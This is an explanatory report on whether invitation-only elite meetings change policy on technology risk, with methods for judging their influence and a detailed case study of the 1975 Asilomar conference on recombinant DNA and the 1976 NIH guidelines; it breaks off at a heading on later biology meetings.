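# Informal elite meetings and their record in shaping policy on technology risk

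## What is an informal elite meeting, and how would one tell that it changed policy?

An informal elite meeting is an invitation-only gathering of influential people that has no legal power to decide policy. Scientists, executives, officials and philanthropists have long used such meetings to discuss technologies that could do great harm, from nuclear weapons and genetic engineering to artificial intelligence. Well-known examples are the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms; the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists discussed the hazards of splicing DNA; and the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

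People who attend informal elite meetings often credit them with treaties, regulations and new institutions. Critics describe them as government by the unelected, or as an expensive way to chat. The factual question is whether governments afterwards did anything they would not have done anyway, which is hard to answer. Oxford University Press's *Do events like Davos really make a difference?*, a mostly friendly account of private policy gatherings, ends by acknowledging that it is "hard to tell if any of these meetings really help change anything".

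### Definition and kinds

Organisers of an informal elite meeting choose who comes, and nothing the participants agree on binds anyone. Delegates to an official summit speak for their governments and can commit them. The Group of 20 belongs with the summits because its participants run governments and can order that their agreements be carried out. Oxford University Press, however, counts it among informal international organisations because it has no treaty behind it.

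An advisory committee resembles an informal elite meeting in that neither can decide anything. But a government sets up the committee, gives it a question and expects a report, while participants in an informal meeting have to find their own way to get their conclusions to officials. Ordinary lobbying differs in purpose, because a lobbyist asks an official for a particular decision on behalf of a particular client, whereas an informal meeting brings several interests together for what the organisers usually describe as discussion. In practice the two overlap. Forums of the Davos type put many funders and decision-makers in one place, and people go there to lobby them.

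Four kinds of meeting recur in the history of technology policy, and they leave very different written records. At a scientists' retreat, specialists spend several days discussing a hazard in their own field, and they often publish a statement afterward. A side event at a large forum, such as a panel, a lunch or the launch of an initiative, is shorter and more public, and comes with a press release. Track II talks are unofficial discussions between citizens of rival states who have access to their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials also attend, in a private capacity. Participants in both may report privately to ministries at home, so the best records are in government files, which are released late, if at all. A private dinner may leave only a guest list and whatever accounts the guests choose to give.

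### Six routes to influence

The smallest effect a meeting can have is to put a subject on the agenda. An official hears that something is a problem, then asks for a briefing, gives a speech or calls a hearing. A researcher can check when the subject first appears in the ministry's papers and whether the official who raised it had attended the meeting. A meeting can also help specialists agree. They arrive with different estimates of a danger and leave with a common one, so officials who later consult any of them get the same answer. To check for this, a researcher can compare what the specialists wrote before and after the meeting.

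Drafting is the easiest route to trace. When participants write a definition, a list of principles or a laboratory rule and officials copy it, researchers can compare the two texts. Carrying messages between rivals is much harder to trace. A participant in Track II talks may learn that the other side would accept a certain limit on weapons, and tell a government that could not have asked directly without seeming to make an offer. If a record of that conversation exists, it is a memorandum that the government has good reason to keep secret.

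Some meetings lead to a new body or fund because donors and future staff were in the same room. The World Economic Forum, for instance, launched the Global Battery Alliance, whose aims include banning child labour and promoting recycling along the battery supply chain. Oxford University Press cites the alliance to show what convening can do. The founding of such a body is easy to date, but a researcher has to trace the body's effect on government policy as carefully as the meeting's role in creating it.

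The last way a meeting can change policy is by preventing stricter rules. Scientists may declare a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or activity, or companies may make a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. Legislators may then drop a law they had been considering. The statute book won't show this effect, even if it is large. To demonstrate it, one has to find a bill or draft rule that was under way before the moratorium or commitment, and some sign that its sponsors dropped it for that reason and not because they had lost the votes.

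### Haas on experts, Kingdon on timing

Two theories from political science, one about whom policymakers trust and the other about timing, help predict when informal elite meetings are likely to change policy.

The political scientist Peter Haas supplied the first. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share a view of a problem and whom policymakers consult on it. In the fuller definition that Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gave to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, its members have four things in common: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. All four matter. Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share training and methods but no common cause; a school of economists with a programme to promote could be an epistemic community. Haas also distinguished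 such a community from an interest group by what its members would do if the facts turned against them. Experts whose causal beliefs had been undermined would withdraw from the debate, and an interest group would carry on. (This is a demanding standard for a meeting of company executives who will gain or lose by the rule under discussion.)

Experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials facing a thinning ozone layer, for example, need an explanation of how the process works and what different actions would do about it, more than they need raw data. Experts who supply that explanation may change what a government sees as its interest, and they narrow ministers' options by explaining why some cannot work. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their view persists after the first alarm has passed.

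On this account, one would expect a meeting to matter most when officials are unsure, the experts really agree, and some of them have access to the bureaucracy. It should matter much less where powerful states or parties already know what they want, a limit Haas himself drew. John Ikenberry's study of economists in the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, published in Haas's special issue, suggested that expert agreement carried weight only in areas removed from political conflict.

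The American political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of policy change in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain it in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), policy changes when three separate streams come together: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to act. This happens only during a policy window, a brief period that an accident, an election or a change of national mood may open. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention shifts much faster than anyone can design a policy, the solution has to exist beforehand, and its advocates wait for a problem to attach it to.

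Meetings can contribute to what Kingdon called softening, in which specialists modify new proposals until they look technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to experts, the public and elected politicians. People test ideas on one another, in his words, "by going to lunch, circulating papers, publishing articles". A private meeting can reveal objections before they defeat a proposal in public. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that a meeting will matter if it leaves a finished proposal with a persistent advocate shortly before a window opens, and that the same proposal will come to nothing in a year when no window opens.

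The two predictions can differ. A case favours Kingdon if experts agreed for ten years and nothing happened until an accident filled the newspapers. It favours Haas if several countries saw the same accident and only those whose ministries employed the experts changed their rules. Both predictions can also be true of the same case. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, tried to combine the two theories by asking which groups of actors, including epistemic communities, belong to Kingdon's streams.

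Neither theory is as well tested as its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on epistemic communities had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, but only 334 had abstracts stating that they applied or tested it. Applications of the framework can also be circular, because a researcher who identifies policy windows by looking for moments when policy changed will find a window for every success.

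It is even harder to credit a particular meeting, because in both theories other channels could replace it. Members of an epistemic community also exchange ideas through journals, conferences and joint research, and lunch is just one item on Kingdon's list. Haas cites the sociologist Diana Crane's work on international scientific groups, in which members' shared beliefs did more to determine outcomes than the channels they used. A researcher could therefore show that a group of experts changed a policy without showing that their meeting made any difference.

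### Outcome levels and evidence grades

People arguing about these meetings often confuse the size of a result with the strength of the evidence that the meeting caused it. This report rates the two on separate scales. The first, the outcome level, records how far a result went.

| Outcome level | Result | Typical sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talk only | A closing statement that no government takes up |
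| 2 | A government takes up wording or an agenda item | A speech, hearing or strategy paper that uses the meeting's terms |
| 3 | A new body, fund or voluntary pledge | A charter, a first grant, a signed promise |
| 4 | A binding rule or treaty | A regulation, statute or ratified agreement |

Level 4 requires much more than level 2. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reserves the term "policy adoption" for the point at which a government selects one idea among competing alternatives and formally makes it public policy. A minister who repeats a phrase from a conference has not adopted a policy in this sense. The levels measure legal form, which is an imperfect guide to importance. A well-funded institute at level 3 may do more good than an unenforced law at level 4. The scale also poorly fits the route in which a meeting prevents legislation, because the visible result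 is a pledge at level 3 while the real effect is that no law is passed.

The evidence grade records how well the link between a meeting and a result is shown. A link is documented if records trace it, such as a draft in a ministry file with a note of its origin. It is plausible if the right people attended, they could reach the officials, and the decision came afterwards. It is asserted if only participants or organisers vouch for it. The grade applies only to the link, so a treaty that certainly exists may have only an asserted connection to the dinner where someone claims to have thought of it.

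### Counterfactuals and process tracing

Suppose a government adopts a safety rule eighteen months after a meeting recommended one. The timing does little to show that the meeting caused the rule. An accident in between may have frightened the public. The ministry may have been drafting the rule already. Both the ministry and the meeting may have borrowed from an older committee report. Or officials may have already wanted the rule and used the meeting to justify it. Haas observed that policymakers sometimes seek expert advice to justify what they have decided to do for political reasons.

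To tell whether a meeting changed policy, one has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without the meeting and cannot be observed. One can start with the state of the official draft before the meeting and the behaviour of similar countries whose officials and experts did not attend. Haas's special issue makes comparisons of this sort, between countries with and without an active expert community and within one country over time. The effect is seldom all or nothing. A meeting may have brought a rule forward by two years, or changed its content, even if the rule would have been adopted anyway.

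Process tracing, the usual method for a single case, tests a causal claim by following documents and decisions step by step. The researcher works out what should have happened at each step if the claim is right (who told what to whom, when, and what that person did next), looks for evidence of it, and tests rival explanations the same way. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorted the tests into four types, according to whether a claim must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

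A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. For example, the claim that participants wrote a ministry's rule fails if the ministry had settled the text before the meeting. A smoking-gun test can confirm a claim. A civil servant's note saying "paragraph 4 taken from the conference draft" would confirm a link, but most true links leave no such note, so its absence weakens the claim only somewhat. Much of what people offer as proof is weaker than either. A minister's use of the word "safeguards" a month after a conference about safeguards is what Collier calls a straw in the wind. The fourth type, the doubly decisive test, confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but it is rare in politics. It would require something like a complete file showing that officials had no plan, received the meeting's proposal, and recorded it as their reason for acting.

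These types of test correspond roughly to the evidence grades. A documented link has passed something close to a smoking-gun test, and a plausible one has passed the hoop tests. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also drew attention to Sherry Zaks's work on rival explanations, which need not exclude one another. For example, the text of a policy may have come from a meeting, while an accident persuaded legislators to vote for it.

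### Why the evidence is skewed

Much of the evidence that process tracing needs is systematically missing, most plainly because of secrecy. Many organisers apply the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Under Chatham House's current wording, participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal who said it, what organisation that person belongs to, or who else was present. An older Chatham House explanation of the Rule also forbade participants to mention that they had learned something at one of the institute's meetings. The Rule is meant to encourage candour, and RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, recommends it to groups for that purpose. Process tracing requires knowing who told what to whom, but the Rule allows a historian to learn only what was said, not who said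 it or who heard it.

Participants' memoirs fill some of the gap, but they tend to credit the meeting with influence. Someone who gave up a week for a conference and later saw the government act has good reason to remember the two as connected. Organisers have a stronger motive, because they need sponsors and guests for the next meeting. Both groups can be sincere and still be wrong, since they know what they said at the meeting but usually don't know what else the minister was considering.

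Meetings that change nothing are also less likely to be recorded, which makes informal elite meetings look more effective than they are. Suppose that 100 meetings took place and ten of them changed policy. Historians write about nine of those ten, because a regulation followed, and about nine of the other ninety. A reader of the eighteen accounts would conclude that such meetings succeed half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

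Jean-Christophe Graz, a political scientist at the University of Lausanne, saw a more basic difficulty than missing files. In *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (2003), he argued that an elite club's influence "hinges, by definition, on loose and informal channels of power". Studies of power ordinarily try to connect what actors have with what they obtain. Graz reasoned that if the connection runs through acquaintance and conversation, no researcher can trace it from a position taken inside the club to a formal political decision outside. He therefore proposed to assume that members are powerful and to study the limits of their power instead. He thought seclusion was the source of both the clubs' appeal and their limits, because it gives members a sense of common purpose but cuts them off from the public institutions that could turn their views into law. A club also appears less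 legitimate as people suspect it of having more influence.

Graz's own article contains evidence against the stronger part of this argument. He reports that a World Economic Forum task force presented a draft proposal for including poor countries in the digital economy to the 2000 Okinawa summit of leading industrial countries. A researcher can examine that claim by comparing the draft with what the governments adopted and with what their officials had written earlier. Any idea that becomes policy, however informal its origins, must eventually turn into a text, funding or an office, and from then on it leaves records. Graz partly concedes this when he writes that some initiatives may lead to real outcomes once they have passed into more formal channels.

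Some of Graz's obstacles were also practical and unrelated to the nature of informal power. He sent a questionnaire to 715 business people who had attended the Forum's annual meetings in both 2000 and 2001. The Forum's director general told him to stop contacting its members and, Graz thought, very likely warned them about him. He received too few replies for statistical analysis. He had more success researching the Forum's origins, finding a 1970 letter in a Geneva university archive that helped him correct the official story of its founding. The obstructed survey is a reason for low confidence, but it does not show that the answer is unknowable.

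Graz is more convincing about effects that never appear in a written text. A meeting may make two officials readier to telephone each other in a crisis, or may slowly change what a generation of executives regards as reasonable. Links of that kind will rarely be more than plausible. But his remedy, to assume that a club has power and study the limits of that power, assumes what needs to be shown, because it cannot distinguish a club with hidden influence from a club with none.

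### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a piece of evidence should count. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, offered guidelines for using it in case studies. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies to other scholars who have doubted that the gain is worth the effort. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe a real meeting.

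Suppose a government adopts a rule on a dangerous technology some time after a private meeting on the subject. The meeting "mattered" if, without it, the government would have adopted no rule or a materially different one. Before looking at any documents, a researcher puts the chance that the meeting mattered at 30%.

The researcher then finds the meeting's draft text in the final rule. If the meeting mattered, the chance of such a find is 60%; it is not higher because officials often rewrite what they borrow. If the meeting did not matter, the chance is 10%, since officials may take a passage from a draft without its changing much. The revised probability is

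(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%.

Now suppose that the find was a participant's memoir giving the meeting credit. If the meeting mattered, the memoir would very probably mention it, say 90%. But participants tend to claim credit anyway, so the chance is 60% even if it did not matter. The calculation becomes

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 39%.

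If the meeting mattered, a memoir crediting it was a more likely find than the text, but the memoir raises the estimate far less. The change depends on the ratio between the chance of finding the evidence if the meeting mattered and the chance if it did not, which is six to one for the text and three to two for the memoir. By the same measure, a memoir that does not credit the meeting is more informative than one that does. If the participant wrote about those years at length and gave the meeting no credit, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 10%.

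The result for the text depends heavily on the 10% chance that the passages would match even if the meeting had no influence. If the researcher discovers that the meeting and the ministry both worked from the same earlier report, matching passages become likely whether or not the meeting mattered. If the 10% rises to 40%, the probability after finding the text is 39%, no better than with the memoir. The memoir also adds little to the text, because a participant who has seen the conference's words in a regulation will claim credit for them in any case. Treating the two as independent would give 79%, but the true figure should stay nearer 72%.

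Failing to find a match between a meeting's draft and the final rule is weaker evidence against the meeting's influence when the draft is secret. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for a British centre that evaluates higher-education programmes, borrows an example from the methodologists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has good evidence that there is none, because the search would have found it. If the researcher can inspect both the draft and the rule, finding no match lowers the estimated probability that the meeting changed policy from 30% to 16%. If the draft is confidential and the researcher has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, finding no match lowers the estimate only to 29%.

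## Did the 1975 Asilomar conference set the rules for genetic engineering?

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to handle experiments that some of them thought might cause new diseases. Sixteen months later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued safety guidelines that followed the conference's scheme in most respects. Organisers of later meetings have often taken Asilomar as a model, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017. The conference strongly influenced what the rules contained, but the records contain much less evidence that the government would have had no rules without it.

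### Gene splicing and its feared hazards

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms and joins a piece from each. One piece, the vector, can enter a living cell, the host, and copy itself there, so the foreign gene multiplies as the cells divide. By 1976, scientists had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They favoured a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12 because they knew it well, but other strains live in the human gut. The fear was that an altered bacterium would escape, or pass its new DNA to its wild relatives, and expose people to a toxin, an antibiotic-resistant infection or genes from a tumour virus. Nobody knew how likely this was, and the obvious way to find out was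 to do the experiments in question.

### From a half-hour discussion to a moratorium

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the work. The fullest account of this and the meetings that followed is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), which draws on the conference tapes and interviews with participants. Fredrickson was an interested party, since he directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued the guidelines himself.

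In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a Gordon Research Conference, one of a series of private summer meetings for scientists, about an enzyme that made splicing much easier. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. Singer and Söll set aside half an hour for it on the last morning, when many people had left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the problem. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) reports that only a slim majority of the participants wanted to publish the request. *Science* printed it that September.

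The Academy turned to Berg, who chose six colleagues and met them for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Their letter, which eleven people had signed by then, appeared in *Science* on 26 July. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One was giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other was splicing in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also asked the director of NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

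No law backed this moratorium, but scientists observed it. One company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a printed notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments. Governments also responded before the Asilomar conference. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments and appointed a working party under Lord Ashby to study them, and a French research agency imposed a similar halt when it reviewed grants. NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974.

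### Four days at Asilomar

Berg drew up the final invitation list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance to get the frankest possible discussion of the risks. They had looked for people doing or planning the research and for experts on its hazards, and had not sought official representatives. By Peterson's count, 83 American and 50 foreign molecular biologists came, with four lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers counted 155 participants in all. Some of the scientists worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference ended.

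The conference did have ties to government. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it, and the guests included DeWitt Stetten, the NIH deputy director who chaired the new advisory committee.

Three working groups brought widely differing proposals. The group on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, sorted experiments into six classes, the last of which nobody should attempt. The animal virus group proposed, in two pages, letting most work proceed under the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis of NIH dissented because he wanted scientists to wait for safer vectors. The third group, on DNA from higher organisms, assigned the highest hazard class to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers splice in random fragments of an entire genome.

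Many participants disliked the plasmid group's recommendations. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that the recommendations might become legislation. James Watson, who had signed the July letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions.

Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Participants no longer had to choose between allowing all experiments and allowing none. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Fredrickson noted that the idea was not completely new, but participants took it up at once, and one group worked late that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes.

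On the third evening Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, introduced a panel on the law. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the government would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how a court might hold them liable for an infection, through negligence or through strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. He added that laboratories were workplaces, so the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on their rules. In Fredrickson's view, these prospects made the scientists determined to leave with an agreement. The sequence of events fits his view, but the organisers had planned from the start to seek a consensus on the last morning.

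The organisers stayed up that night to draft a statement, and had until noon to get it approved. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and a large majority agreed. After a morning of amendments the lunch bell rang, and Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen of Stanford protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. Time pressure contributed to the near-unanimity. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who was scornful of the exercise, said years later that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

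The participants never discussed the draft's section on monitoring compliance, and the organisers left it out of the published version. The organisers sent the Academy a possible monitoring scheme separately, as their own suggestion.

### What carried over into the 1976 guidelines

NIH had created its advisory committee almost five months before the conference, so the committee could have begun work before the scientists met. Some accounts date its first meeting to 26 February 1975, and Peterson wrote that NIH "re-convened" the committee after Asilomar, as if it had met before. Fredrickson dated the first meeting to 28 February, the day after the conference closed. His date is the most credible, because the committee met to adopt the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the organisers did not finish drafting that statement until the night of the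 26th. NIH therefore had no text of its own when the scientists met. The claim that Asilomar shaped the rules passes an important test, though this does not prove it.

The committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Many scientists thought its summer draft was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. A new subcommittee with more cautious members rewrote the draft, and the full committee tightened it in December. NIH held a public hearing in February 1976 and released the guidelines on 23 June.

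The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* can be compared with the guidelines described in Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, ranging from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 is the standard laboratory strain with suitable vectors, EK2 is a system weakened until it can barely survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals.

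| Subject | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical containment | Four levels: minimal, low, moderate, high | Four levels: P1 to P4 |
| Biological containment | Weakened hosts and vectors for riskier work | Three levels, with a numerical limit on survival for EK2 |
| DNA from harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with the host | Minimal | P1 with EK1 |
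| DNA from harmless bacteria that do not | At least low | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Random fragments of bird or non-primate mammal DNA | Moderate, weakened host | P3 with EK2 |
| Random fragments of primate DNA | Moderate, weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal virus DNA | Moderate, usually with a weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3; less once shown to be harmless |
| DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Deferred | Prohibited, along with DNA from some tumour viruses |
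| Toxin genes | Deferred | Prohibited for very potent toxins |
| Cultures over 10 litres that make harmful products | Deferred | Prohibited, with exceptions for work of direct social benefit |
| Spreading drug resistance | Moderate or high, for human pathogens | Prohibited if new to the microbe and a threat to a drug's usefulness |
| Deliberate release into the environment | Not addressed | Prohibited |
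| Enforcement | Left to investigators until national codes existed | Local committees, certification in grant applications, NIH review |

The NIH guidelines kept the main structure of the Asilomar statement, with four grades of laboratory matched to estimated risk, weakened organisms as a second barrier, and a short list of experiments that nobody was to do yet. Both documents also started strict and provided for revision as evidence came in. NIH's changes mostly made the rules tougher. Under the Asilomar statement, a scientist could have cloned primate DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory with a suitably weakened host. The NIH guidelines required either P4 or EK3 for the same work, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do it. NIH was more lenient in a few places. For example, the conference had deferred work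 with any toxin gene, while NIH prohibited only work with genes for very potent toxins.

When the National Institutes of Health (1976) released the guidelines, it described its task as translating the broad Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules, and added that the conference would have allowed research under less strict conditions. Many of the same people worked on the conference and the guidelines. Eight of the 14 committee members whom Singer listed for July 1976 appear on Fredrickson's list of people at Asilomar. One of them, Waclaw Szybalski, had voted against the conference statement.

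### Would NIH have written rules anyway?

NIH would probably have set rules for genetic engineering without the Asilomar conference. By October 1974 it had a committee with instructions to devise guidelines, and it could make scientists follow them without a new law. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, explained in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most money for this research was federal, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing funding.

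In Britain, Ashby's working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and recommended containment. Singer judged the British guidelines of 1976 similar to the American ones, although the British prohibited no experiment outright. This suggests that a competent committee was likely to recommend graded containment, and that the American meetings had more influence on the list of forbidden experiments than on containment. The comparison is imperfect because Brenner sat on Ashby's working party and helped to organise Asilomar, and because the July 1974 letter had prompted the British inquiry.

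The letter's effect on NIH is even easier to trace. Berg's group had asked for a committee to develop procedures that would "minimize the spread of such molecules within human and other populations" and to devise guidelines for investigators. The committee's official charge, as NIH reproduced it, used the same words. This evidence is close to conclusive, and it gives the one-day meeting at MIT, with seven scientists and an observer, a better claim than Asilomar to have caused the government to act. NIH had a few precautions for hazardous viruses before 1974, but there is no sign that it had a plan for recombinant DNA.

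Asilomar probably changed the timing and content of the rules. Without it, the committee would have begun in 1975 with no agreed scheme, and even with one it took sixteen months. The moratorium might not have lasted that long. Watson had already turned against it, and in 1976, with interim rules in force and much of the work allowed again, a colleague warned Fredrickson that scientists were close to mutiny over the delay. The committee could have borrowed the National Cancer Institute's rules for tumour viruses, as the virus group proposed. It could also have started from the plasmid group's paper, which Fredrickson described as a template for the committee's later work, but that paper was written for the conference.

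A fair rating for the guidelines on the outcome scale is level 4 for federally funded laboratories and level 3 for private ones. NIH had no power to regulate, and government lawyers warned it that it could not issue "rules" in the legal sense, but the guidelines were binding on anyone with an NIH grant. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients abroad, and NIH penalised him through his grants. Asilomar's link to the content of the guidelines is documented, but its effect on their timing is only plausible.

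### Cambridge, Congress and private industry

The agreement did not settle the matter with the public. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held long hearings on whether to allow the research and appointed a review board of seven residents, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. The dispute ended in 1977 with an ordinance that added containment requirements to NIH's and provided for health monitoring. Other cities passed ordinances too, and Peterson found that most of them built on the NIH guidelines. The scientists' scheme thus became local law, with additions that residents had insisted on.

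Congress came close to passing a national law. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for members of Congress (Johnson, 1982). Some bills would have halted all the research until the risks had been assessed, and others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Two got through full committee, one in each chamber, but none reached the floor.

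It is plausible at best that Asilomar prevented this legislation. Peterson attributed the bills' failure partly to scientists who lobbied to keep the subject with NIH, and they would have had a much weaker case without guidelines already in force. But Peterson also blamed disagreements within Congress, and scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 were concluding that the worst fears were unfounded. The moratorium and the conference had also helped to alarm the public, so the same scientists may have provoked some of the bills that they later helped to defeat.

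The failure left private industry outside the rules. An interagency committee persuaded the other federal agencies to adopt the guidelines, but a company spending its own money could ignore them. Most companies chose to comply, and firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the NIH committee. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, narrowed the gap by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. A 1980 Senate bill would have required companies to tell the government about their work, but Congress took no action on it.

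NIH soon began to loosen the rules. It made the first substantial cuts in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for much of the work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, and Allan Campbell, who had attended it, had proposed going further in April 1981 by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

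Baltimore changed his mind after the evidence of danger had faded, as Haas would expect of a member of an epistemic community. But this is weak support for Haas's theory, because as a molecular biologist Baltimore also had selfish reasons to want fewer rules. Walters estimated that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most.

### Weapons, human genetics and the public

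The best-known complaint about Asilomar is that scientists regulated themselves in private. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Participants had received a similar complaint on the third day of the conference, in an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The signatories wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. Participants did not formally discuss the letter at the conference. The organisers had invited one of the signatories, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

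In his 1982 history of the controversy, Sheldon Krimsky objected to the choice of participants, the unclear way of reaching decisions, the narrow limits on discussion and the handling of dissent. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky thought the organisers could have sought nominations from specialists in infectious disease, issued an open call for papers, and included environmental groups and people concerned with workplace safety. The historians Susan Wright and J. Benjamin Hurlbut have similarly argued that the organisers had already decided whose knowledge counted by treating genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory safety.

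The organisers' defence was largely practical. They had promised a meeting of the scientists involved, and they thought a small expert group would examine the risks more frankly. According to Peterson, leading researchers also feared that debate about the technology's uses would overwhelm the work on safety, and that Congress or a regulatory agency would then impose sweeping restrictions that would be hard to undo. Krimsky himself admitted that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. This is a reasonable defence of a short meeting on laboratory precautions, but a poor reason for letting the same meeting decide whether the research should resume.

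The narrow guest list may also have hurt the science. Anderson complained that hardly anyone present had experience of handling dangerous microbes, and called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who voted against the statement, wished that ecologists with a global view had been there. The main technical fear was that K-12 might become a dangerous gut microbe, and scientists did not dismiss this as a serious hazard until a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Fredrickson countered that the plasmid group's paper already contained the relevant calculations and that participants had no time to absorb them. If he was right, a longer meeting would have helped more than a broader guest list.

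NIH partly addressed the complaint that the public had been left out. For the February 1976 hearing, Fredrickson revived a dormant advisory committee and appointed ethicists, a federal judge and two college students to it. At the end of 1978 NIH added 14 members to the main committee, six of them from outside biology.

The organisers also set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In June 1982, the committee considered adding a prohibition on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson reported that it decided against this because it thought the 1972 treaty banning such weapons already covered the work. After a presidential commission reported on altering human genes in November 1982, the committee agreed to review experiments that put new genes into patients. By 1985, a working group chaired by Walters had written guidelines for judging these experiments.

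## Have later biologists' meetings restrained dangerous research?

Several groups of biologists have tried to repeat what Berg and his colleagues did in the 1970s. Since 2014 they have met, usually by invitation, to discuss editing human embryos, making pathogens more dangerous, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. Governments later restricted all three. But a Chinese scientist defied the call for caution on embryo editing within four years, and laboratory accidents probably determined when the US paused pathogen experiments. The rule on mirror-image organisms is the most likely of the three to have resulted from a meeting, though nobody can make such organisms yet.

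### Napa and the first edited babies
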